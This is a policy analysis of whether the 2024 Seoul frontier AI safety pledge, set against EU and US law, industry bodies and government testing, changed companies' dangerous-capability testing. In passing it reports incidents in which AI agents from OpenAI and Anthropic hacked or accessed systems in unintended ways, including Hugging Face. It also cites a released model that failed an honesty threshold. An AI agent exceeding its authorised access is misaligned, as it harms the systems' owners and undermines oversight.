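Z.ai may also have doubted that its models counted as frontier AI under the pledge. American government testers at CAISI (2026) found that its GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. A model six months behind is arguably outside the pledge's definition. That argument is weaker for hacking, where GLM-5.2 was level with a model that Anthropic had released only four months earlier.

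On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its controls. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the reason was the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. On its page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai wrote that this ability had "developed faster than we expected" late in training. The model scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of exploiting flaws.

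Z.ai, a signatory, found a dangerous ability and delayed a release because of it, which is close to what the pledge was for. But the pledge is an unlikely cause. Z.ai had signed it 27 months earlier, had never published thresholds for when it would delay a release, and said the scores surprised it. That October, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* carried an item headed "Kimi curbs cyber offense", about models from Moonshot, which never signed the pledge.

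## Evidence from the arrival of binding law

When sixteen companies signed the Seoul pledge in May 2024, neither the EU nor any American state had a law in force that required them to test models for severe risks. The EU's duties began in August 2025 and California's in January 2026. A signatory that started testing only after those dates was probably responding to the law, while one that started earlier either had another reason or was preparing for a law it expected.

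### What the laws require

According to CSET, the AI Act requires companies whose models pose "systemic risk" to evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that these duties would cover only five to fifteen companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*. But *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) puts the number of models above that threshold at about 33. Some of the smaller Seoul signatories probably have no model that large and therefore none of these duties.

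The Act leaves open how to evaluate a model, and the Code fills that gap. Before releasing a model, a company that follows the safety chapter has to:

1. identify the risks, which always include weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation;
2. run state-of-the-art evaluations for each risk, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour;
3. estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be;
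4. compare the result with risk levels it wrote down in advance, leaving a margin in case the tests underestimated the model;
5. go ahead only if the risk is acceptable, or else add safeguards and start again.

The company also runs lighter tests during development, at points it chooses in advance, and sends a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules.

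California's law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework on their websites and follow it. The framework must describe the company's thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law's definition of catastrophic risk, which xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) quotes, covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have contributed by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. Each company chooses its own tests. The Future of Life Institute lists matching provisions in New York's RAISE Act and in an Illinois law, SB 315.

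| Law | Adopted | Duties begin | Enforceable from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for the most advanced models | 21 May 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Published 10 July 2025 | Voluntary | Through the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Final version signed 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

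For a year, the EU's duties applied but the Commission could not fine anyone for ignoring them. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Martino Lena (2026) describes these powers in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*.

### Who signed the Code

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters, on transparency, copyright and safety. Eight of them had also signed the Seoul pledge. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show another way that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright duties.

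| Position on the Code | Seoul signatories |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI |
| Signed the safety chapter only | xAI |
| Refused to sign | Meta |
| Not on the Commission's list | 01.AI, G42, Inflection AI, Magic, MiniMax, Naver, Nvidia, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Meta refused the Code, but it must still comply with the Act and find its own way of showing that it does. Soder and Prović expect regulators to look harder at companies that choose their own method.

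### xAI's four frameworks

xAI comes closest to a signatory that acted only once the law applied. It set itself a deadline of 10 May 2025 to replace its February draft and let the date go by, as The Midas Project found and Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. In July Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the company's lack of safety reporting on Grok 4 "reckless", according to Fortune. The EU's duties began on 2 August, and xAI published a full framework on 20 August.

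It has since published two more versions.

| Version | Nearest outside deadline | Risks covered | Numerical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 (draft) | Paris summit, the same day | Malicious use, loss of control | Placeholders |
| 20 August 2025 | EU duties began 18 days earlier | The same two | Answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries; lie less than half the time on a test of honesty |
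| 30 December 2025 | California's law took effect 2 days later | The same two, with California's definition of catastrophe | Unchanged |
| 30 June 2026 | EU enforcement began 33 days later | The Code's four | None in the sections on risk |

All four versions of xAI's framework came out within five weeks of a date set by others. xAI missed its only self-imposed deadline by more than three months. The outside dates include the Paris summit as well as the legal deadlines, although the Seoul pledge carried no penalty and xAI had only a draft by then.

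The August version draws little from the Code. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) leaves out harmful manipulation, and its limit on restricted queries measures how well the safeguards work, whereas risk levels under the Code are meant to be based on what the model can do. Its honesty limit comes from the February draft, which gave 50% as an example. So xAI seems to have finished the document it had started for the Paris summit. Either the start of the EU's duties or the criticism in July may have led xAI to finish it sooner.

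California's law changed even less. The December version opens by stating that it complies with the law, and it replaces xAI's own definition of a catastrophe (more than a hundred deaths, or $1 billion in damage) with the law's. The benchmarks and limits are the same as in August.

The law's influence is clear in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), published in June. A footnote credits the Code for the framework's four risks, and its list of evaluation methods matches the Code's item for item, including "proxy evaluations for classified materials". The framework also commits xAI to a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year and to releasing a model only if the risks are acceptable. But its sections on risk no longer name any benchmarks or give any numbers. The August version covered less, but it included benchmarks and numbers that an outsider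 could check a model against.

*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which Gallagher wrote for The Midas Project, reports that xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, a week after publishing its August framework. The model scored 71.9% on the honesty test, where the limit was 50%. xAI had run the test and reported the result, but it released the model anyway, arguing that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. The EU's duties were already in force, though fines were still a year away.

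### Mistral's missing framework

Mistral signed both the pledge and the Code but still had no published framework in June 2026. This breaks the promise it made in Seoul, but not necessarily the Code. Signatories to the Code must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework within five business days of confirming it. They have to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, a limit that CSET criticised. Mistral may therefore have sent the AI Office a framework that nobody outside has seen. If so, EU law may have led Mistral to produce a framework when the pledge had not.

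In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral objected that the index penalises open models, which let businesses build in the safety controls they need. That may be a fair complaint about the grades, but the AI Act's exemptions for open-source models do not cover those with systemic risk, and the Seoul pledge makes no exception for open models.

Mistral's case is typical. No signatory is known to have published a first framework since March 2025, when the EU's duties for general-purpose models were still months away. Binding law has led companies to rewrite their existing frameworks, but has not visibly led any new company to publish one. This is partly to be expected, because EU law does not require publication and the state laws cover only large developers.

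### Testing before the law required it

Other signatories were testing before August 2025. Amazon published its results for Nova Premier in July, and G42 launched its risk leaderboard in February. Neither had a legal duty to do so at the time, but both could have been preparing for one. The AI Act got its final approval on the day the companies signed in Seoul, so any later test could have been done in anticipation of the Act.

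The risks that the frameworks cover help to separate the two explanations. Companies had mostly ignored one of the Code's four risks, harmful manipulation. In METR's comparison, only one of the nine late adopters with a framework, Nvidia, covered it. By the summer of 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had added it, as had Anthropic in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Gallagher describes as written to satisfy California's law. All four had signed the Code's safety chapter. If the companies that published around the Paris summit had been writing mainly for the EU, they would probably have covered manipulation from the start.

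Meta, the company that refused to sign the Code, rewrote its framework in April 2026. It added loss of control to its existing sections on cyberattack and on chemical and biological weapons, but did not add manipulation. The three dangers it covers are roughly those in California's definition of catastrophic risk. METR also listed no manipulation risk for OpenAI or Amazon in December 2025, though both had signed the Code. Even so, the pattern suggests that companies waited until the law was finished before fitting their frameworks to it.

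In mid-2025, shortly before the EU's duties began, CSET judged that the safety chapter went "far beyond current industry practices". It cited a review in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive tests for dangers such as biological terrorism. This also suggests that anticipation of the Act was not a strong force, since more companies would otherwise have been ready. The same finding counts against a strong effect from the pledge, which was by then fourteen months old.

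Companies' anticipation of binding law is much easier to see after the summer of 2025. Microsoft was using New York's law to choose which models to test, ten months before the law's duties begin. Two days before enforcement started, Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported OpenAI's account of how its safety work fits the Code. Anticipation therefore explains the revisions to companies' frameworks better than it explains the first versions.

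### What the law did not copy

If the law required everything in the pledge, nobody could separate their effects by looking at what companies do. The differences between the law and the pledge are therefore informative.

| | Seoul pledge | EU Code | California's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public framework | Yes | Summary only, where necessary | Yes |
| Dangers to cover | Severe risks of the company's choosing | Four named risks, plus any others the company identifies | Catastrophic risks, as the law defines them |
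| Tests | Evaluations "as appropriate" | State-of-the-art evaluations for each risk | Company describes its own |
| Stopping if the risk is too high | Yes, "in the extreme" | Yes | Only if the company's own framework provides for it |
| Largest fine | None | 3% of global turnover, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation |

The publication of frameworks is the clearest case where the pledge explains companies' behavior better than EU law does. The EU asked only that officials could see a framework, so a company preparing for EU rules in February 2025 had no need to put its own online. Six companies did so anyway, although they were also following a custom that Anthropic and OpenAI had started.

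Tests of whether models can automate AI research are a more doubtful case. They were common in the frameworks of the Seoul period, and the Code does not list automated AI research among its four risks. Amazon was still running these tests in January 2026, perhaps because of its own framework rather than the law. But a regulator could easily treat a model that speeds up AI research as part of the risk of losing control, in which case the tests would also serve the Code.

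The promise to stop seemed to be the best test of the pledge's effect. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index found that companies' frameworks became fuller as legal deadlines approached. It also found that four companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. These findings may suggest that companies expanded the parts of the pledge that were backed by law and retreated from the part that was not.

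Both halves of that conclusion are weak. OpenAI is among the companies that the institute credits with fuller frameworks, but the latest version it lists for OpenAI dates from April 2025, three months before the Code was finished. The newest versions from Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are all from April 2026, when California's law had been in force for three months and EU enforcement was still more than three months away. The institute's grading sheets use xAI's August 2025 version, although xAI had replaced it in December.

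More importantly, the Code does contain a stopping rule. Signatories agree to proceed with a model's development, release or use only if they find the risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and reassess it. Three of the four companies that weakened their promises had signed the Code, so they retreated on a point that the law had copied. Comparing the copied and uncopied parts therefore cannot show that the law kept companies to the rest of the pledge.

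The Code's rule may be easier to comply with than the old promises. Each company decides what counts as acceptable, and nobody could enforce the rule until two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence. Anthropic's original promise was stricter because it tied a pause to capability thresholds fixed in advance. Gallagher recounts how Holden Karnofsky, who helped design that promise, explained its removal in February 2026. He wrote that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that they had them could force a slowdown while competitors kept building. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure.

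His account matters for testing as well as for pauses, because a company that must stop if a test goes badly has a reason to hope for a reassuring result, and perhaps to test less thoroughly. Paragraph IV of the pledge creates the same incentive, at least as written. But Anthropic made its promise eight months before Seoul, so the pledge did not cause that promise or the pressure that came with it.

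### How much of the law came from Seoul

The pledge could also have worked through the laws, if their drafters borrowed from it or from the frameworks it produced. In Europe, it could have influenced only the Code, which specifies how companies carry out the AI Act's duty to evaluate the most advanced models. The duty itself would exist without Seoul, because it was already in the text that the Council approved on the day of the pledge.

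The Code resembles what companies were already promising. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compared the sixteen safety and security commitments in the Code's third draft with the public documents of more than a dozen companies. For most measures, it found matching passages from at least five companies. In a talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, co-author Siméon Campos described the Code's frameworks as companies' existing safety policies under another name and its model reports as "basically system cards".

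This is consistent with CSET's view that the Code went far beyond industry practice. The mapping counts a measure as having a precedent if five companies had written something relevant, even if most others had not and those five did not always follow it.

The mapping also can't show that the drafters copied anything, and it covers model cards as well as frameworks, but it gives a rough idea of the pledge's contribution. Only three companies had frameworks before Seoul, and nine more followed. Without those nine, it would have been harder to find five companies with matching passages. If the pledge accounts for about five of the nine, as the earlier trend suggested, it gave the drafters noticeably more industry precedent to cite. They could still have written much the same Code from the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

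Soder and Prović describe the Code as giving legal weight to existing norms. They count the Seoul pledge among the sources of those norms, alongside the G7's Hiroshima process, British guidance and the American government's risk management framework. In their account, the Code adds detail and enforcement. For example, Seoul's signatories agreed to manage risks in general, whereas the Code specifies which risks to test for, when to test and how to document it. These additions, which the Seoul pledge lacked, are the parts of the Code that bear most directly on testing.

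The case that the pledge influenced binding law is stronger for the American states, where no duty to publish a framework existed before it. Gallagher argues that California and New York built their laws around voluntary frameworks because legislators could pass nothing without working with the industry's own approach. That fits the statement from Senator Wiener's office that SB 53 "codifies" voluntary commitments. Neither account shows how much the pledge mattered, since Anthropic and OpenAI had invented this kind of document in 2023 and legislators could have taken it from them directly. The pledge made the idea respectable because two governments backed it and most of the large American developers signed it. That probably made a framework law easier to pass, though nobody has shown that it would have failed otherwise.

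The law also leaves some choices to companies. Martino Lena points out that the AI Office has to enforce rules whose key terms providers still partly define, including what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. A late adopter that first made those choices for its Seoul framework may now be using them to comply with the law.

The first enforcement cases are unlikely to clarify this. In October 2026, Euronews reported on the Commission's response to incidents at the leading labs (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had frameworks before Seoul, so the Commission's findings will reveal little about the companies whose behaviour the pledge was most likely to change.

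## Evidence on industry bodies, government institutes, customers and investors

All nine late adopters that published a framework did so before the EU's duties began, so any other cause must have been present by early 2025. One candidate is the promise seven companies made to the White House in July 2023. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended it to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. No such federal rules followed, so the promise still applied to Amazon, Meta and Microsoft when they published their frameworks for the Paris deadline.

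The other pressures worked through different channels and began at different times.

| Pressure | How it could lead to tests | When it began |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Sets conditions for members, shares methods and helps pay for new tests | 2023; Amazon and Meta joined the day before the pledge |
| Government testing institutes | Test companies' models and share methods with them | Promises of access in November 2023, American agreements from August 2024 |
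| Customers | Could refuse to buy a model without test results | No clear date |
| Investors | Could press companies to reduce their legal and financial risks | No clear date |
| White House Joint Commitment | Signatories promise outside audits and internal controls | 29 September 2026 |

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Their joint announcement, posted by Google as *Frontier Model Forum*, lists advancing technical evaluations and benchmarks among the new body's aims. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024. At the end of 2025 the Forum's board was still made up of one representative from each of these six companies.

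According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, a company that wants to join must publish guidelines for evaluating and mitigating the risks of its frontier models. It must also show that it assesses their safety throughout their life, that an assessment can delay or suspend a release, and that it supports third-party evaluations. These conditions overlap heavily with the Seoul pledge, but the Forum can reject applicants, whereas nobody checked the companies that signed in Seoul.

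In practice, the Frontier Model Forum's membership rules did not lead any company to produce a framework. Amazon and Meta joined almost nine months before they published theirs. When they joined, the Forum mentioned only a track record of building safety measures into development. Either it accepted something much thinner than a framework as "guidelines", or it added the condition later.

The Forum also defines a frontier model more broadly than the pledge does. For membership purposes, the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines it as one that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. A model about six months behind the leaders, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2, would probably meet that definition even if it falls outside the pledge.

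### What the Forum published, and when

Most of the Frontier Model Forum's advice on frameworks and testing came after the pledge, and some came because of it. In August 2024 the Forum introduced its new work on safety frameworks by pointing out that every member had signed in Seoul and therefore had to publish a framework before the Paris summit. The Forum's brief *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, written when only a handful of companies had a framework, draws explicitly on the pledge. Its footnotes match each recommended part of a framework to one or more of the pledge's numbered paragraphs.

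The brief is more specific than the pledge about tests. It recommends that companies:

- cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and cyberattack, the two areas on which members agreed;
- describe how they plan to evaluate their models;
- say how often they will do it, for example after every twofold, fourfold or sixfold increase in capabilities.

Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all covered weapons and cyberattacks in their first frameworks. They may have followed the Forum's brief, but they had also promised the White House in 2023 to test for biological and cyber risks.

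The Forum's work on frameworks is therefore partly an indirect effect of the pledge. If the Forum would have done this work later without Seoul, or not at all, then treating its advice only as a separate cause underestimates the pledge's effect. The Forum might well have written something similar anyway, since three of its members already had frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) credits the Forum with a "key role in pioneering" frameworks, which is generous, because Anthropic and OpenAI had written theirs before it issued any guidance.

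The Frontier Model Forum's contribution to testing methods is easier to see. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published on 22 April 2025 according to the Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* page, describes three kinds of assessment.

1. **Relative assessments** compare a new model with an older one that the company already considers safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, for example, the company can infer that it adds little biological risk.
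2. **Bottleneck assessments** look at the step that experts think stops most attackers. If that step is laboratory skill, testers check whether the model can get a novice through laboratory procedures.
3. **Threat simulations** cover a long stretch of an attack. Novices work through a safe imitation of the steps, some with the model and some without, and testers measure how much more often the first group succeeds.

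A company whose model is behind the frontier can usually stop after the first kind. That is a sensible use of resources, but it means a company slightly behind the leaders could follow the Forum's approach and never run a test specific to weapons. Microsoft's 2025 framework, which had two rounds of testing, worked similarly.

The resemblance doesn't show that Microsoft learned this from the Forum. Microsoft published its framework ten weeks before the Forum's report, and the report describes mainly what members were already doing. Most of the Forum's other detailed guidance came even later. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), for instance, came out that August. The Forum did publish a brief on thresholds on 7 February 2025, but that was three days before the Paris summit, too late to have much influence on the frameworks members were about to release.

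Before Seoul, the Forum had also begun helping to pay for tests. Its four founders and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023. The first round gave $4 million to twelve recipients, some of whom worked on biosafety evaluations and on ways to detect dangerous capabilities. One grant supported a 322-question virology test with text and images. Another went to Nemesys Insights for about a thousand prompts on bacterial threats.

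Nemesys tested Amazon's Nova Premier and Nova 2.0 Lite, so the fund is the most concrete link between the Forum and a late adopter's tests. The fund existed before the pledge, so the pledge can't have caused it. But Amazon might have hired Nemesys without the fund. The Forum could hardly have paid for tests on this scale itself, since its operating revenue was only $3 million in its 2025 financial year.

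Members also signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about "capabilities of concern". A company that hears of a dangerous ability in a competitor's model has a reason to look for it in its own. In the same month the Forum proposed that companies publish some details of their biological tests, share others only with trusted experts and keep the rest private. If members follow that advice, the public record will understate their testing relative to that of companies that test less but have nothing to withhold.

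### Did the Forum's members test more?

Of the seventeen late adopters, only Amazon, Meta and Microsoft belong to the Forum. Their frameworks are clearly stronger on testing than those of the other fourteen. The last column of this table counts the frameworks that, in METR's comparison, have capability thresholds, a promise to draw out a model's full abilities and a testing schedule.

| Late adopters | Number | Published a framework | Framework has all three testing elements |
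|---|---|---|---|
| Forum members | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Not members | 14 | 6 | 1 |

G42 is the only non-member with all three elements. If the four strongest frameworks were distributed at random among the seventeen companies, the chance that all three members would have one is 4 in 680, or about 0.6%. Forum membership is therefore associated with better plans for testing. Amazon and Meta have also published much fuller test results than xAI, a competitor outside the Forum.

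The Forum admits only companies that can show a record of safety work, so its members may have stronger safety practices for reasons other than membership. The three members are also among the largest companies in the world, and all three made the 2023 White House promise. Nvidia, the closest comparison, is just as large, made the same promise and signed in Seoul, but it never joined the Forum, and its framework has none of the three elements. This is consistent with the Forum having an effect, but Nvidia is mainly a chip maker and has less reason to test its own models.

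Meta's record is also evidence against a quick effect from membership. Meta had been a member for almost a year when it published its brief model card for Llama 4, and it published its detailed report on Muse Spark a year later.

The effect of joining the Forum is even harder to separate from the effect of signing the pledge. Every Forum member signed in Seoul, so there are no members without the pledge to compare them with. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum and signed the pledge one day apart.

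Microsoft is the only company whose timing helps separate the pledge's effect from that of Forum membership. It joined the Forum in 2023 but still had no published framework when it signed the pledge months later. It released one two days before the Paris summit opened, so the pledge's deadline explains the publication better than membership does. This argument doesn't apply to testing, because Microsoft's red team dates from 2018, before both the Forum and the pledge.

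### Government testing institutes

A government institute can run its own capability tests on a company's model. This adds to the total amount of testing but does not necessarily change what the company does. An agreement with an institute could change the company's behavior if the company learns better methods from the institute, or tests more carefully because it does not want officials to find a danger it missed.

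This pressure began before the pledge, when eight of the later signatories agreed at Bletchley Park to deepen access to their models before release. The first formal American agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, came three months after Seoul. In its announcement, NIST said the evaluations would build on President Biden's executive order on AI and on promises companies had made to his administration, but did not mention Seoul. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) noted that the agreements came during a growing push for regulation, including a controversial AI bill in California. Neither company was a late adopter, so the agreements provide little evidence about the pledge's effect.

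On 5 May 2026 the American institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with Google DeepMind and two late adopters, Microsoft and xAI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. The agreements provide for evaluations before and after release, and developers may hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testing such models shows what they can do more directly than Amazon's simulations, which ran with content filters on. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

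Microsoft made a similar agreement with the UK AI Security Institute. The institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes joint work on methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and research on how chatbots behave with users in sensitive situations. The announcement contains no promise to test every model Microsoft releases. In ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*, Microsoft's Natasha Crampton said that tests for national security risks need expertise that only the government institutes and agencies have, and that the work would lead to safer products for customers. The article does not quote her giving the Seoul pledge as a reason.

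But these agreements also overlap with the pledge. Paragraph I of the pledge, in AGORA's copy, invites signatories to consider outside evaluations, including those by their home governments, as appropriate. When Microsoft gives CAISI a model to test, it is doing something it agreed to consider in Seoul. If the pledge made Microsoft more willing to sign with CAISI, the tests that follow are partly an effect of the pledge, and an estimate of the pledge's effect that holds the agreement fixed would leave them out.

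The dates suggest that this influence was small. If paragraph I had pushed companies to work with their governments, one would expect agreements with several signatories soon after May 2024. The first two agreements were with companies that already led in testing. The next three came twenty months later under a different administration, and NIST credits that administration's policy for them. Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro to the British institute only after release.

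South Korea, which co-hosted the summit, signed an agreement with OpenAI only in June 2026. According to IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI already had agreements with institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan. The Korean institute and OpenAI plan to develop a framework for evaluating AI security and an assessment suited to the Korean language and society, which is preparation for testing rather than testing itself.

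In August 2026 the White House also finalised a voluntary scheme for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The scheme could become an important source of tests, but *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed the text, the measures it would use or the start date. Until it does, outsiders will struggle to tell whether a company ran its next cyber test because of the scheme or would have run it anyway.

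### Customers and insurers

A large customer could refuse to buy a model until its developer showed that it had tested for dangerous capabilities. A cloud provider could require the same before hosting a model, and an insurer could charge more to cover an untested one. Any of these could strongly affect a company that needs the business. They are hard to study because most contracts are private, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a clause was added in 2023, before the Seoul pledge, or in 2025, after it.

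Companies speak about their customers in general terms. When Amazon joined the Forum, its general counsel, David Zapolsky, spoke of "experiences our customers trust" and of safeguards to protect consumers. Crampton spoke similarly of safer products. Cohere went furthest, and its framework gives business customers' expectations as a reason for safety work. None of the three mentioned a customer who had asked for a test of whether a model could help with weapons.

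Customers may have little reason to demand such tests. If a model helps someone make a pathogen, most of the victims will have no contract with the developer, so its customers bear only a small part of the harm. They have much more reason to worry about leaked data, unreliable answers and attacks on their own systems.

Hacking is the most likely exception. If a business gives an AI agent access to its network, the agent could harm that business, and the incidents of 2026 have drawn attention to that risk. Customers may therefore have started to ask for cyber tests, but this pressure would be too recent to explain what late adopters did around the Paris summit.

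A few remarks by executives are thin evidence. They show only that the companies have not publicly credited customers with any specific test, so customers may still have had influence. Procurement rules, cloud providers' terms and insurance policies from before and after May 2024 would be much better evidence.

### Investors and the courts

Companies that sell shares to the public have to warn buyers about serious risks, which gives them a reason to find out what their models can do. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a Reuters report that Anthropic, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots. The company also wrote that its models' autonomous abilities could increase the potential for harm, because errors, misalignment or security exploits may have consequences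 in the real world.

The passages are about legal liability. They might lead an investor to want tests of autonomous behaviour, but a warning protects the company whether or not it runs such tests. They also came more than two years after the pledge, long after Anthropic had started testing, and are unlikely to reflect pressure that influenced the late adopters' first frameworks.

Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, would make a better test because they were listed long before Seoul and describe their risks to investors every year. If the sections on AI began to discuss dangerous capabilities or testing only after May 2024, and mentioned the pledge, that would suggest that the companies saw it as a commitment with financial consequences. If the same language was there in 2023, the pledge probably had little effect on what they told investors.

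Lawsuits could also give companies a reason to test. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the incident in which its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The plaintiffs allege a breach of computer-fraud law and cite California's law on frontier AI to argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. If OpenAI tests more because of this case, that would be due partly to the incident and partly to the law.

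Commercial pressure can also work against testing. According to Duball's summary of emails seen by the *New York Times*, OpenAI staff raised concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the hack. Executives wanted the testing done faster, and it went ahead without appropriate security checks. In the invented example of a company that tests when the pressures on it reach 3, every pressure raised the total. Competition to release models quickly would lower it, and a company might need a pledge just to keep testing at its previous level. The pledge could therefore have worked even if a company's testing stayed the same after it signed.

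### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published a new set of promises by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives its title as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", though it is also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. All six companies had signed the Seoul pledge. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign the accord.

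The companies agreed to use internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. They will work with independent auditors, and a committee of each company's board will review reports on the controls. Recent hacking incidents shaped the text. The Korea Herald's *Trump, AI CEOs sign safety pact* (2026) reports that the companies promised to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their agents did so.

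Like the Seoul pledge, the Joint Commitment on Frontier AI has no announced enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding", and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as a start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a step towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions unanswered.

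The agreement has closer deadlines than the Seoul pledge, which gave companies almost nine months to publish a framework. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported in December that the agreement's signatories would hire outside auditors by the end of that month and had set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

The Joint Commitment can't explain any test from before the incidents that led to it, so it doesn't affect the record up to the summer of 2026. After that, it is another possible cause of any new test at Meta, Nvidia or xAI. For Nvidia, it would be a likelier cause than the Seoul pledge, because Nvidia's 2025 framework promised so little about testing. If Nvidia now starts to monitor its models' dangerous abilities, it will have done so about two and a half years after Seoul but within months of the Joint Commitment.

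It is less clear whether the Seoul pledge influenced the Joint Commitment itself. All six companies already had frameworks they could build on, three of which came after the pledge. But the Joint Commitment's promises concern audits and control of a company's own systems more than thresholds for weapons, and the hacking incidents are enough to explain why the White House wanted those promises.

More pledges followed within weeks. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, which includes a promise of shutdown mechanisms (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it was too weak. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse, 4 December) described the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible development that grew out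 of a meeting with King Charles III. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the signatories.

Mistral signed the Paris Call, but a company can sign a pledge without carrying it out. That June, Mistral still had not published a framework under its Seoul pledge.

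## Studies that could isolate the pledge's effect

Economists and political scientists have studied for decades whether voluntary promises change what companies and governments do. Their findings are about pollution and currency rules, so we can infer little from them about AI testing. But researchers studying the Seoul pledge could use some of the same methods, though they could also easily repeat some of the same mistakes.

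### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined. Like the Seoul pledge, the programme had no penalties. It set no targets for individual companies and offered them little beyond good publicity and technical advice. The EPA reported that the country had reached the 50% goal in 1994.

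Bi and Khanna (2008), in *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, give several reasons not to credit the programme with all of the fall in releases. Companies already had to phase out two of the chemicals under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Releases of those two fell by 86%, compared with 40% for the other fifteen. Companies also had reason to expect stricter air-pollution rules. And because the EPA measured cuts from 1988, a company that joined in 1991 could get credit for cuts it had already made.

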